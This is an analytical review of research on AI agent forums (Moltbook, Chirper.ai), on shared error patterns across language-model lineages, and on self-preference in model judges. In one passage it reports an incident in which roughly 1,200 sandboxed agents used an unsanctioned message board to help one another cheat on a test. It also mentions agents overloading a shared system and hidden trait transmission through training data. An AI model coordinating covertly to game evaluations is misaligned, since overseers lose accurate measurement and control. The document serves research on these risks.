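The evidence that agents join like-minded forums is weaker than it looks, because an agent writes its first post for a particular forum. An agent that reads a few cybersecurity threads before posting will sound like the cybersecurity forum even if it arrived there by accident. Li and colleagues found that agents' profiles explained only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts fit their forums. In all 42 forums, first posts matched the forum better than the profiles did. The researchers interpret this as sorting that goes beyond declared interests, but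 agents that adjusted to a forum on arrival would produce the same result.

A better test would use what each newcomer had written elsewhere before joining, but few agents would qualify. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Let There Be Claws* that 88.3% of posting agents used only one forum in Moltbook's first 12 days.

The difference in how long agents stayed is about two days, and the method may exaggerate it. Li and colleagues compared each post with the average of all the other posts in its forum that week, including others by the same agent. An agent that posts a lot therefore pulls the average towards its own posts and looks more typical. In the "crustafarianism" forum, for example, 153 agents wrote an average of 47 posts each.

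The forum "usdc", named after a digital currency, converged most. Only 2% of its 1,209 agents first posted there in the second half of the period, so newcomers can't explain much of its later convergence. Across the 42 forums, those with more late arrivals converged less. Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that a stable core helps a forum develop its own language. If so, departures or a few repetitive accounts may matter more to convergence than attracting newcomers.

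Typical posts also got higher scores from other agents' votes, which could reinforce a forum's style by making such posts more visible. The effect is small. The published coefficient of 0.28 is for log(1 + score), so being 0.1 closer to the forum's average is associated with a 3% increase, approximately, in 1 + score. The median post scored zero.

### What the robustness tests leave open

Li and colleagues ran four tests of their results:

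- When they shuffled the scores within each forum, the link between typical writing and votes disappeared.
- When they shuffled the dates of posts, the real trend beat all 1,000 shuffled versions in 22 of the 23 forums with rising similarity.
- After they removed changes common to the whole platform, similarity still rose in 32 of the 42 forums, clearly so in 21.
- When they compared only posts on the same topic within a forum, similarity rose in 103 of 170 cases, but clearly in only 27.

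Chance and platform-wide drift are therefore unlikely to explain the convergence. The topic test, however, leaves open the possibility that much of it came from forums narrowing their subject matter. None of the tests separates selection from influence.

The warning from Shalizi and Thomas applies to Moltbook because the archive doesn't include owners' instructions, which may affect both whom an agent associates with and how it later behaves. The vocabulary of "agentinfrastructure", for instance, shifted from general technical terms to regulatory ones. Its members may have copied one another, received similar instructions from their owners, or reacted to the same news.

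Zerhoudi and colleagues question whether Moltbook's forums have distinct subjects. They sorted posts from the first 40 days into 13 topics and examined 863 forums. They found nearly every topic in 92.5% of the forums and a clear focus in only 12 forums. The travel forum had no posts about travel. Most of the agents they studied (97.9%) never posted in a forum that matched their profile.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Forums about agents' memory and agents' finances might both count as "AI and technology" in a list of 13 topics, yet use quite different words. Li and colleagues also studied only the more active forums, over a longer period. Even there, newcomers' first posts were only moderately closer to their own forum than to another. Together, the studies suggest modest sorting by language in a minority of forums.

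### Following and influence on Chirper.ai

The earlier comparison of Chirpers when one followed another comes from Chirper.ai. Farnoosh Hashemi and Michael Macy studied 32,000 accounts and 7 million posts on the platform from April 2023 to May 2024 for *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*. Each account keeps a memory of its past actions and chooses its next one from a menu that includes posting, replying and following.

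Hashemi and Macy found that accounts were on average 1.91 times as similar to those they followed as to those they didn't. They describe this as a greater tendency to follow similar accounts, but the figure compares degrees of similarity, not probabilities of following. They represent each account by the average of its posts, so if that average includes posts written after the follow, the measured similarity also reflects some influence from the followed account.

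Similarity between connected accounts then rose about sixfold over a year. It also rose among 4,805 accounts whose creators had given them no "backstory", the personality description most Chirpers start with. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with accounts influencing each other, but call their work descriptive, not causal. A change that affected every account, such as the platform's switch to different language models around July 2023, could also have made connected accounts more alike.

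Knowing an account's neighbours only slightly improved predictions of its political leaning. Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an account's political posts leaned liberal or conservative. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the model scored 64 using the account's backstory alone and 69 when it also used the neighbours' posts and opinions. Even that gain could reflect selection, since accounts may have followed others that already shared their politics.

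Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) separated the two processes more carefully in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*. They had GPT-4o mini score the language of about 20,000 Chirpers every week, from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine). Individual scores fluctuated over the year, but accounts consistently followed others with similar scores more than would be expected in randomly rewired networks.

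The researchers measured selection by modelling which new follows appeared between unconnected accounts, and influence by testing whether an account's score moved towards the previous week's average among the accounts it followed.

| Period | New follows | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–8 | Favoured similar accounts | No clear effect |
| Weeks 17–32 | Slightly favoured different accounts | No consistent effect |
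| Weeks 33–48 | Favoured similar accounts again towards the end of the year | Moved towards the accounts they followed |

In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation in score reduced the odds of a new follow by 17.5%. The preference disappeared in weeks 9 to 16, about when the platform changed models, so the timing may reflect the new models rather than a natural stage in a network's growth. Follows also depend on opportunity, because the platform offers each Chirper a short list of possible actions, usually drawn from recent activity, and the list may already favour certain accounts.

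Both Chirper studies found signs of influence, but long-standing Moltbook agents showed none. Memory could explain the difference, because Chirper.ai gives each account a summary of its past interactions, so one exchange can affect the next. The platforms differ in many other ways, but the contrast is a reason to expect more influence among agents that keep a record of their interactions.

### Who chose the forum

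On both platforms, a person creates each agent and usually writes its instructions. On Chirper.ai, that person can then only watch. On Moltbook, they can keep prompting the agent and could tell it where to post, in which case any sorting would reflect their choice rather than the agent's.

One group on Moltbook looks very much like a like-minded cluster. Among the 100 most connected agents, Price and colleagues found 14 accounts that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano and posted in the same few forums. Their names included "XNO_Scout" and "XNO_Advocate_Bot", after the currency's trading symbol. These agents probably clustered because somebody built them for the same purpose.

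The platform's design also affects where agents post. Moltbook's instruction files used the general forum in every code example, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 63.4% of all posts there. On 8 February, Moltbook introduced limits on agents in their first 24 hours, which cut the average number of forums they used in that period from 1.42 to 1.04. A researcher who saw only the posts might mistake either pattern for the agents' own preference.

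In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to measure how much of the activity on Moltbook was autonomous. Moltbook agents wake up on a schedule, so those acting alone should post at regular intervals, while a person's prompts should make the timing irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by their mean, then classified agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to analyze were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

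These shares are doubtful, partly because Moltbook changed the schedule on 5 February, during the 14 days studied. An agent that posted every four hours for five days and then every half hour for another five would have 30 long intervals and 240 short ones, with a mean of 0.89 hours and a standard deviation of 1.10 hours. The ratio of standard deviation to mean would be 1.24, so the method would classify the agent as human-influenced even though it followed its schedule exactly.

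Ning Li treats irregular posting times as a sign of human influence and relies on a 44-hour shutdown to validate this. Owners had to log their agents in again afterward, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which Li interprets as human-influenced agents returning first. But elsewhere Li attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before human operators did. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents and attributed it instead to automated scripts posting in bursts, because one account's median gap between actions was 0.012 seconds.

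The share of activity that is autonomous is therefore unknown. Even regular post timing wouldn't show who chose the forum, because an agent can post every four hours in a forum its owner picked.

### Contact without much exchange

Replies are stronger evidence than a shared forum that agents interact, as members of a cluster do. In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) compared Moltbook's reply network with random networks in which each agent had the same numbers of incoming and outgoing ties as in the real one. Moltbook's network divided more distinctly into groups, but Hou and Ji caution that human-written prompts and the platform's design may have produced some of this structure.

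Agents also mostly responded to whatever appeared in their feed. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents were comments on new posts with fewer than ten upvotes, while 0.8% were mentions.

The agents seldom had sustained exchanges. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, only 3.3% of interactions between pairs went both ways, compared with 22% of follow ties on Twitter. In 91.4% of threads with comments, the original author never returned. The researchers' automated classifier found disagreement in just 0.01% of message-reply pairs.

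Sorting therefore can't be the main reason for the lack of correction on Moltbook. If the hinge buyer posted its misreading of a certificate there, an agent in the same forum might know better and still not object. Even if it did, the buyer would probably not come back to read the reply.

### The models behind the accounts

Agents that sort by topic and writing style, which are parts of their policy, may not sort by lineage. If agents built on Claude, GPT and Gemini were equally likely to post in "usdc", the forum's mix of models would match the rest of Moltbook. But if people who build trading agents tend to prefer one model, a trading forum could fill with agents of that lineage even if no agent chose the forum based on lineage.

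None of these studies records which model each agent used. Fadaei and colleagues report that Chirper.ai ran on a pool of models, but they describe the pool only for the platform as a whole. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 1.5% of agents named a model in their profile, and 89% of those profiles named Claude. These descriptions are unverified, and the agents that provide them may not be typical.

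If Claude's share were 89%, researchers might learn little from even a complete record about whether agents prefer others running the same model, because there would be so few agents running other models to avoid. A platform could collect the data by asking for each agent's model at registration and logging later changes. Researchers could then compare the mix of models in each forum with the mix among agents that had the same topics and owners' instructions.

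### A message board that agents organised

Agents can also organise themselves where nobody intended them to. In July 2026, agents running in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) at OpenAI began using a shared message board to help one another cheat on a test. Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the incident with two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and puts the number of agents at about 1,200 over seven days.

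METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls the board "unsanctioned", so developers had not connected the agents in advance. The case is strong evidence that separately launched agents can find a common channel and cooperate on a large scale. It is not evidence that they prefer their own lineage, because all of them were OpenAI's agents and had no other developer's agents to choose from.

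## How far different models make the same mistakes

A cluster of agents built on one model lineage is dangerous only if its members make the same mistakes and outsiders don't. Several research groups have measured how often language models share errors, mostly on multiple-choice tests. Models clearly share more errors than they would if each failed at random. It is much less clear how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions, since some questions are hard for all models.

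### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose two models answer ten questions about quality certificates, each with four options. For simplicity, A is always the right answer.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | A | A |
| 6 | A | B |
| 7 | B | A |
| 8 | B | B |
| 9 | C | C |
| 10 | B | D |

Both models get 60% right. They both fail on questions 8, 9 and 10, and give the same wrong answer on two of them. Researchers have several ways to turn a table like this into a number.

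| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both err | 2 of the 3 questions that both missed | 67% |
| The same, if each picked a wrong option at random | 1 of 3 wrong options | 33% |
| Error correlation | (0.3 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.6) | 0.58 |
| CAPA | (0.70 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) | 0.49 |
| Same wrong answer when at least one errs | 2 of the 5 questions that either missed | 40% |

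Error correlation compares how often both models fail (30% of questions) with how often both would fail if their errors were unrelated (0.4 × 0.4, or 16%). It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same questions. It counts question 10 as a shared failure even though the models gave different wrong answers, and that difference can matter. If the furniture maker's buyer and reviewer misread a certificate in different ways, their disagreement at least gives someone a reason to check it.

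Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced CAPA, or chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, partly to make this distinction:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two models give the same answer on 70% of the questions. By chance, they would both be right 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and pick the same wrong option another 5% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × ⅓), for a total of 41%. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. The full version uses the probability a model gives each option instead of only its final answer. Two models can give different final answers even when their probabilities are nearly the same, for example if one gives A 51% and B 49% and the other gives A 49% and B 51%.

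The measure in the last row of the table comes from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), which then corrects it for chance. This measure fits the reviewer's job best because it counts the errors that a second model would fail to expose.

### Agreement across hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, using over 12,000 multiple-choice questions from each leaderboard. When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

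Kim and colleagues then estimated how agreement on errors varied with what two models had in common. Their published coefficients imply the following differences in agreement, relative to two models of average accuracy made by different companies.

| Change to the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 percentage points | +2.2 percentage points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 percentage points | Not consistently known |
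| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 percentage points | +13.5 percentage points |

On HELM, which includes the GPT and Claude families, accuracy mattered far more than developer in whether models made the same mistakes. Two strong models from different developers were more likely to share a wrong answer than two average models from the same one. On Hugging Face, lineage mattered more, perhaps because many of its open-weight models are adapted from the same few base models.

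In a third dataset, which was closer to office work, twenty models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description. Kim and colleagues compared each model's ratings with human ones, and the differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. The correlation was 0.02 higher when two models came from the same company, which could be chance.

Models sold by different companies can also be related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A furniture maker that used one to check the other would get little independent checking, despite using two vendors.

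Goel and colleagues, using CAPA, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Both studies use models from 2025 or earlier, and today's models are much more accurate. If the trend has continued, agents from different leading developers now share more of their remaining errors than these figures suggest.

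### Judges that share the mistake

A model that reviews another's work without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without a key, and separately measured how similar each model was to each judge.

Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84 across all judges. After the researchers controlled for the models' actual accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

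The effect extended to similar models from other families, so picking a reviewer from another company doesn't ensure a neutral one. Shared mistakes can also skew a review without any favouritism. In a simpler test, Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also marked down better models, because it counted their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

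### The same forecasts from three developers

Models may pick the same wrong answer on a multiple-choice test because the wrong options were written to be tempting. Forecasting questions have no such options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. An error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

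The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models are "a single oracle with noise".

Some questions had been settled as early as 2019, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Without those, 414 questions remained and the average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would miss an answer that had leaked to only one or two models, or that left them only moderately confident.

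A bigger problem is that the measure produces high correlations by itself. Both models' errors subtract the same outcome, so both jump together whenever the outcome changes. Suppose two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the questions turn out "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and each forecaster's random numbers have a variance of 1/12, so

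error correlation = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

The errors of two people guessing at random would therefore correlate about as strongly as Claude's and Gemini's. The models forecast much better than chance, so the comparison isn't exact, but a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82 isn't enough on its own to show that they share a way of thinking. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions, and may not be inflated in the same way.

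The same study has better evidence that different models make the same mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of between 7 and 14 percentage points. An agent that asked all three for a second opinion would tend to get an overestimate from each.

### How hard questions make models fail together

Models can fail on the same cases even if they have nothing in common. Suppose that 80% of the bad certificates the furniture maker receives are easy to spot and 20% are hard, and that the buyer and the reviewer err independently within each group.

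| | Easy certificates | Hard certificates | All certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer misses | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Reviewer misses | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Both miss | 0.06% | 16% | 3.25% |

Each agent misses 10% of the bad certificates, and more than 3% are missed by both. If all the bad certificates were equally hard to catch, both would miss only 1%. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25 because the same certificates are hard for both agents. Neither agent influenced the other, and they needn't share any training data.

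Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this could account for much of what earlier studies found. (Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.) They reanalysed data from both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(*a* × ability + *d*)

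Here *d* is higher for easier questions, *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. After fitting this formula, they subtracted each predicted probability from the model's actual result and correlated the remainders. The excess correlation shrank sharply, and on HELM some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

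But the adjustment can also remove shared mistakes that matter. The analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, and Jo and colleagues fit it separately to each answer option. If nearly every model wrongly reads a parent company's certificate as covering all the company's factories, the formula attributes the mistake to a hard question with a tempting wrong option. The leftover errors then exclude this shared misreading, even if any human buyer would have read the certificate correctly.

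Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by changing which models they included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models looked unrelated, although they presumably share designs and training data. The similarity among them became visible as models from other developers were added, because the added models could answer some of the questions that had looked hard. A monoculture is therefore most difficult to measure when all the models available for comparison are alike.

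Better statistics can't settle the question either. Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline with enough hidden variables can make models look independent, however similar their answers. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as ordinary. For HELM, they conclude that the data can't show whether the models are independent or too alike to compare. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a more detailed analysis split the models into two groups, which matched the models' makers and families better than subject skills such as mathematics. Some of the shared error there does therefore follow lineage.

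Goel and colleagues also considered question difficulty, but only to explain why similarity rises with accuracy. They ruled it out as a major cause because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. That finding doesn't show how much of the similarity at a given level of accuracy comes from difficulty.

### What remains after the adjustment

In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) applied a similar adjustment to 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, while the median correlation after adjusting for question difficulty was −0.018. These are different measures, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the agreement came from difficulty. Also, only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared.

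An average close to zero doesn't rule out clusters, because the average would be near zero even if the models formed two tight groups. The method estimates each question's difficulty from the same answers it is then used to explain, so the leftover errors on a question roughly cancel out across the models. If some pairs end up above zero, others must end up below. To find clusters, a researcher has to look at which pairs are higher than the rest.

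*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested 24 models and ranked all 276 pairs by how similar their errors were after adjusting for difficulty. The top two pairs each came from a single model family, with Microsoft's Phi first and Meta's Llama second.

Zinner found almost no tendency for models that fail alike to come from the same developer. Zinner used an algorithm to group models by their shared failures, then compared the groups with the models' developers on a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect one. The score was 0.012 for 127 models from six developers. In a separate test, where ten models answered 1,500 new questions, the score was −0.071. Models from different families in that test still shared slightly more errors than the difficulty of the questions explained.

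Two strong models can also be unusually similar on one task and not on another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared how far models deviated on 62 tasks. Within one group of leading models, the deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for how much all the models deviated on each question. Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12. A furniture maker can't assume that a single figure for Claude and Gemini applies to certificates.

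### When difficulty still matters

To estimate how many bad certificates will get past both its agents, the furniture maker doesn't need to know why the agents fail on the same ones. In the example above, 3.25% get through, whether the agents share a blind spot or the certificates are badly printed.

The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. If a certificate is hard to assess because it omits the factory's address, no model can assess it well, and the company should ask for a document that gives the address. If it is hard only for language models, a person or a lookup in the certifier's database would catch the error. A reviewer from another lineage helps only with errors specific to the buyer's lineage. The worked example has no such errors, so replacing the reviewer with an equally accurate one from another developer would change nothing.

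A simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates how shared errors can affect people. In it, 20 employers each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected. But an applicant whose résumé is just hard to read has nowhere else to apply. A small hinge maker with unusual paperwork could be in the same position.

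*Monoculture or Multiplicity* describes research that makes the opposite complaint: equally accurate models give the same person very different results, so the outcome depends on which model a company happens to use. This variety is useful to someone checking an order because it reveals doubtful cases.

### Why models err alike

Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause, since every large developer trains on much of the public internet. If many web pages confuse a company's certificate with its factories' certificates, models from all developers may learn the same mistake. Spiro found a hint that models inherit human errors this way. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters' bias varied across topics much as the models' does, with a correlation of 0.87. But that correlation is based on only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared in the smaller set of later questions.

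Developers also train models on other models' output, which is called distillation. The new model can pick up the old one's mistakes along with its skills. Both models normally come from the same company, which is why Goel and colleagues left same-developer pairs out of their trend. But when a company distils a competitor's model, the two may share errors that no one would expect from their names.

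The later stages of training may make models more alike. In these stages, developers teach a model to follow instructions and then adjust it towards answers that people or other models prefer. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors grew more similar as accuracy rose, and that this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes monoculture among trading agents to the second step. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues concluded that changing the network's design from the usual transformer to Mamba may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

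Competition could produce similar errors even between models with different data and designs. Roth (2026), in *The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis*, borrows from finance the principle that an efficient market leaves no easy profits. Suppose three cheap models each get 80% of questions right and together cost as much as one better model that gets 82% right. If the cheap models' errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so anyone could beat the better model for the same price. In an efficient market, such bargains shouldn't exist, so the cheap models must fail on many of the same questions.

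Roth derives a similar result for two other ways of combining models:

- If sending each question to the most suitable model brings little gain, no model can be much better than the rest on a common and recognisable type of question.
- If a reliable judge picks the best of several answers and still brings little gain, the models must often all fail at once.

Quarterly data on commercial models fit the theory. Combining models brought only small gains, and their errors were concentrated on the same hard questions. But the argument shows only that if a market is efficient, it can't contain models with usefully different errors. It doesn't show how the market would eliminate them. The data also come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so the dispute about difficulty applies to them.

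Other traits pass mainly between models built on the same base model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned owls. Filtering the data for visible signs of the trait didn't prevent this, but the effect largely vanished when the two models had different bases. Roughly, this is because copies start from the same internal settings, so a small adjustment that makes one imitate the other's numbers also moves it towards the other's remaining habits.

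Simon Schrodi and colleagues later traced most of the effect to a few places in the text where a model with another preference would have written something different. They also found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. These experiments involved preferences and harmful behaviour, not factual mistakes, but they suggest a way for errors to spread within a lineage without affecting other models. For example, a developer that trained its next purchasing model on the current one's records could pass on habits that nobody had noticed in them.

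Finally, models can fail together because they receive the same bad input. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures rose 4.3-fold. This was a stress test and did not measure how often such conflicts occur. Wrong evidence that the models could have recovered from had a modest effect on an older set of models and no clear effect on a newer one. If the hinge supplier sends the same misleading document to the buyer and the reviewer, the document may matter more than which lineages their models come from.

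### Identical agents in the same situation

Copies of one model take the resemblance furthest. Anthropic describes several experiments in which agents running on the same model, with much the same instructions, made the same choice from an enormous range of options:

- Thirty agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
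- In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When a group of agents each had to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to one another.
- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then all cheated in the same round, which lowered everyone's reward.

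None of these choices is a factual error. Naming a branch "mvp-game-loop", for example, causes trouble only when many agents do it at once. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a computing system with limited capacity, and each tried to get its own jobs through by repeating its requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

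*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) studied this kind of crowding in a game where agents repeatedly choose between two actions and the minority wins. A better model's advantage shrank as more players used it, and the evidence is consistent with copies of the model making the same moves. The equivalent for hinge buyers would be a thousand agents all judging the same supplier to be the best value on the same morning.

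### Shared error within and between lineages

The harm from sorting by lineage depends on how many more errors agents share within a lineage than between lineages. Results differ quite a lot among the studies that allow a comparison.

| Study | Same lineage compared with different lineages |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Agreement on errors 6.6 points higher for the same company, and a further 7.6 for the same architecture |
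| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Agreement on errors 2.2 points higher for the same company |
| *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* | Two sibling pairs ranked first and second of 276 after adjusting for difficulty |
| Zinner | Groups of models that fail alike hardly match developers |

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between families. Bugaud didn't adjust for question difficulty, which should raise both figures but affect the gap less, because all the models faced the same questions. The gap may still be smaller in other settings, because ten of the 15 same-family pairs came from one Qwen family, in which three of the five models were versions of the same small model.

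Models from the same family don't always make the most similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. Adding a checker from the Gemma family therefore didn't make the checks more independent. Pairing a model that hesitated to give a verdict with one that gave verdicts readily helped more, though the study compared only six arrangements.

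Tieman and Markou offer a way to look for such differences without knowing any model's family. They used a compression program to compare 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended chat prompts. If two answers share patterns, the program can compress them into less space together than separately. They then removed the part of the result that depended only on the answers' length and choice of characters. Pairs of models that wrote more differently were less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, even after controlling for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. A buyer could still apply this test to a prospective reviewer's public writing in a market where Agent2Agent hides the model.

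To see what the gap between lineages could mean in practice, suppose again that the buyer and the reviewer each miss one bad certificate in ten. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, both miss

0.01 + 0.09 × *r*

of the bad certificates. The table applies Bugaud's correlations to 1,000 bad certificates.

| Reviewer | Error correlation with the buyer | Bad certificates that both miss |
|---|---|---|
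| Fully independent | 0 | 10 |
| Different lineage | 0.53 | 58 |
| Same lineage, different model | 0.67 | 70 |
| Copy that makes identical errors | 1 | 100 |

By these figures, a reviewer from another lineage would catch 12 more bad certificates than a related reviewer would, and 42 more than an exact copy would. The harm from sorting therefore depends heavily on whether a cluster consists of related models or copies of one model.

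## How a group keeps an error alive

Those figures cover a single review. If one reviewer misses a mistake, other agents may still catch it later when they discuss the order, read old records or compare suppliers' ratings. A cluster entrenches the mistake only if it weakens most of these later checks too.

Suppose the purchasing agent again assumes that a parent company's certificate covers a factory nobody has inspected. That belief can then pass through five steps.

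| Step | What could correct the error | What sorting takes away |
|---|---|---|
| An agent produces it | The certificate's small print or the certifier's database | Nothing, since the agent is working alone |
| Another agent reviews it | A reviewer that reads certificates differently | That reviewer |
| A group discusses it | A member that has contrary evidence and insists on it | Members likely to have such evidence |
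| Agents save it in shared notes | A warning or a link to the source | Agents likely to write the warning |
| Ratings guide the next choice of partner | Poor ratings from wary or disappointed buyers | Raters outside the cluster |

### Review by a similar agent

The reviewer is likely to be a related model, given how often Claude Code chose Claude as judge. It may approve the order because it misreads certificates in the same way as the purchasing agent. The judges studied by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues approved wrong answers for the same reason. It may also approve because the purchasing agent's reasoning reads like its own. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a model's tendency to favour its own work or that of related models.

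In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models compare their own summaries of news articles with summaries by other models and by people. The models tended to prefer their own. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text, the models' preference for it rose as their recognition improved.

But a judge may prefer its own work because the work is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's score with a "gold" judgement, used as a proxy for true quality, and counts only the difference as bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) keep the answer fixed and change the judge. They had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge pairs of answers, and no judge saw its own answers.

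Judges from all four families favoured answers from their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the available credit and the other families' answers 46% on average. Only about 8 points of that gap were specific to the Qwen judge, because judges from the other families also gave Qwen 54%. The Yi judge was as biased as the Qwen judge, even though it gave about 50% to Yi and 50% to the rest, because the other judges gave Yi only 42%.

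Familiar wording seems to explain much of this. Judges found their relatives' text about twice as predictable, token for token, and the bias shrank by 61% once Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, though they don't claim that familiarity caused the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference only in text that judges found highly predictable, using a ratio where 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions.

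Labels alone can also affect how models score work. To remove the influence of wording, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then score one another's choices from 1 to 7. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The researchers then told judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, and half of these labels were false. Judges gave an average of 4.9 to sets labelled as their own and 4.5 to the others, regardless of which model had chosen them.

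*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a different pattern in models judging medical answers. They favoured their own answers even without labels, and revealing the models' names reduced the bias by about 8%. The two results are compatible, because a written answer contains wording familiar to the model that wrote it and a list of story elements doesn't. The judges also favoured answers from their own family about as much as their own, so another model from the same family may be no more neutral than a copy of the same model.

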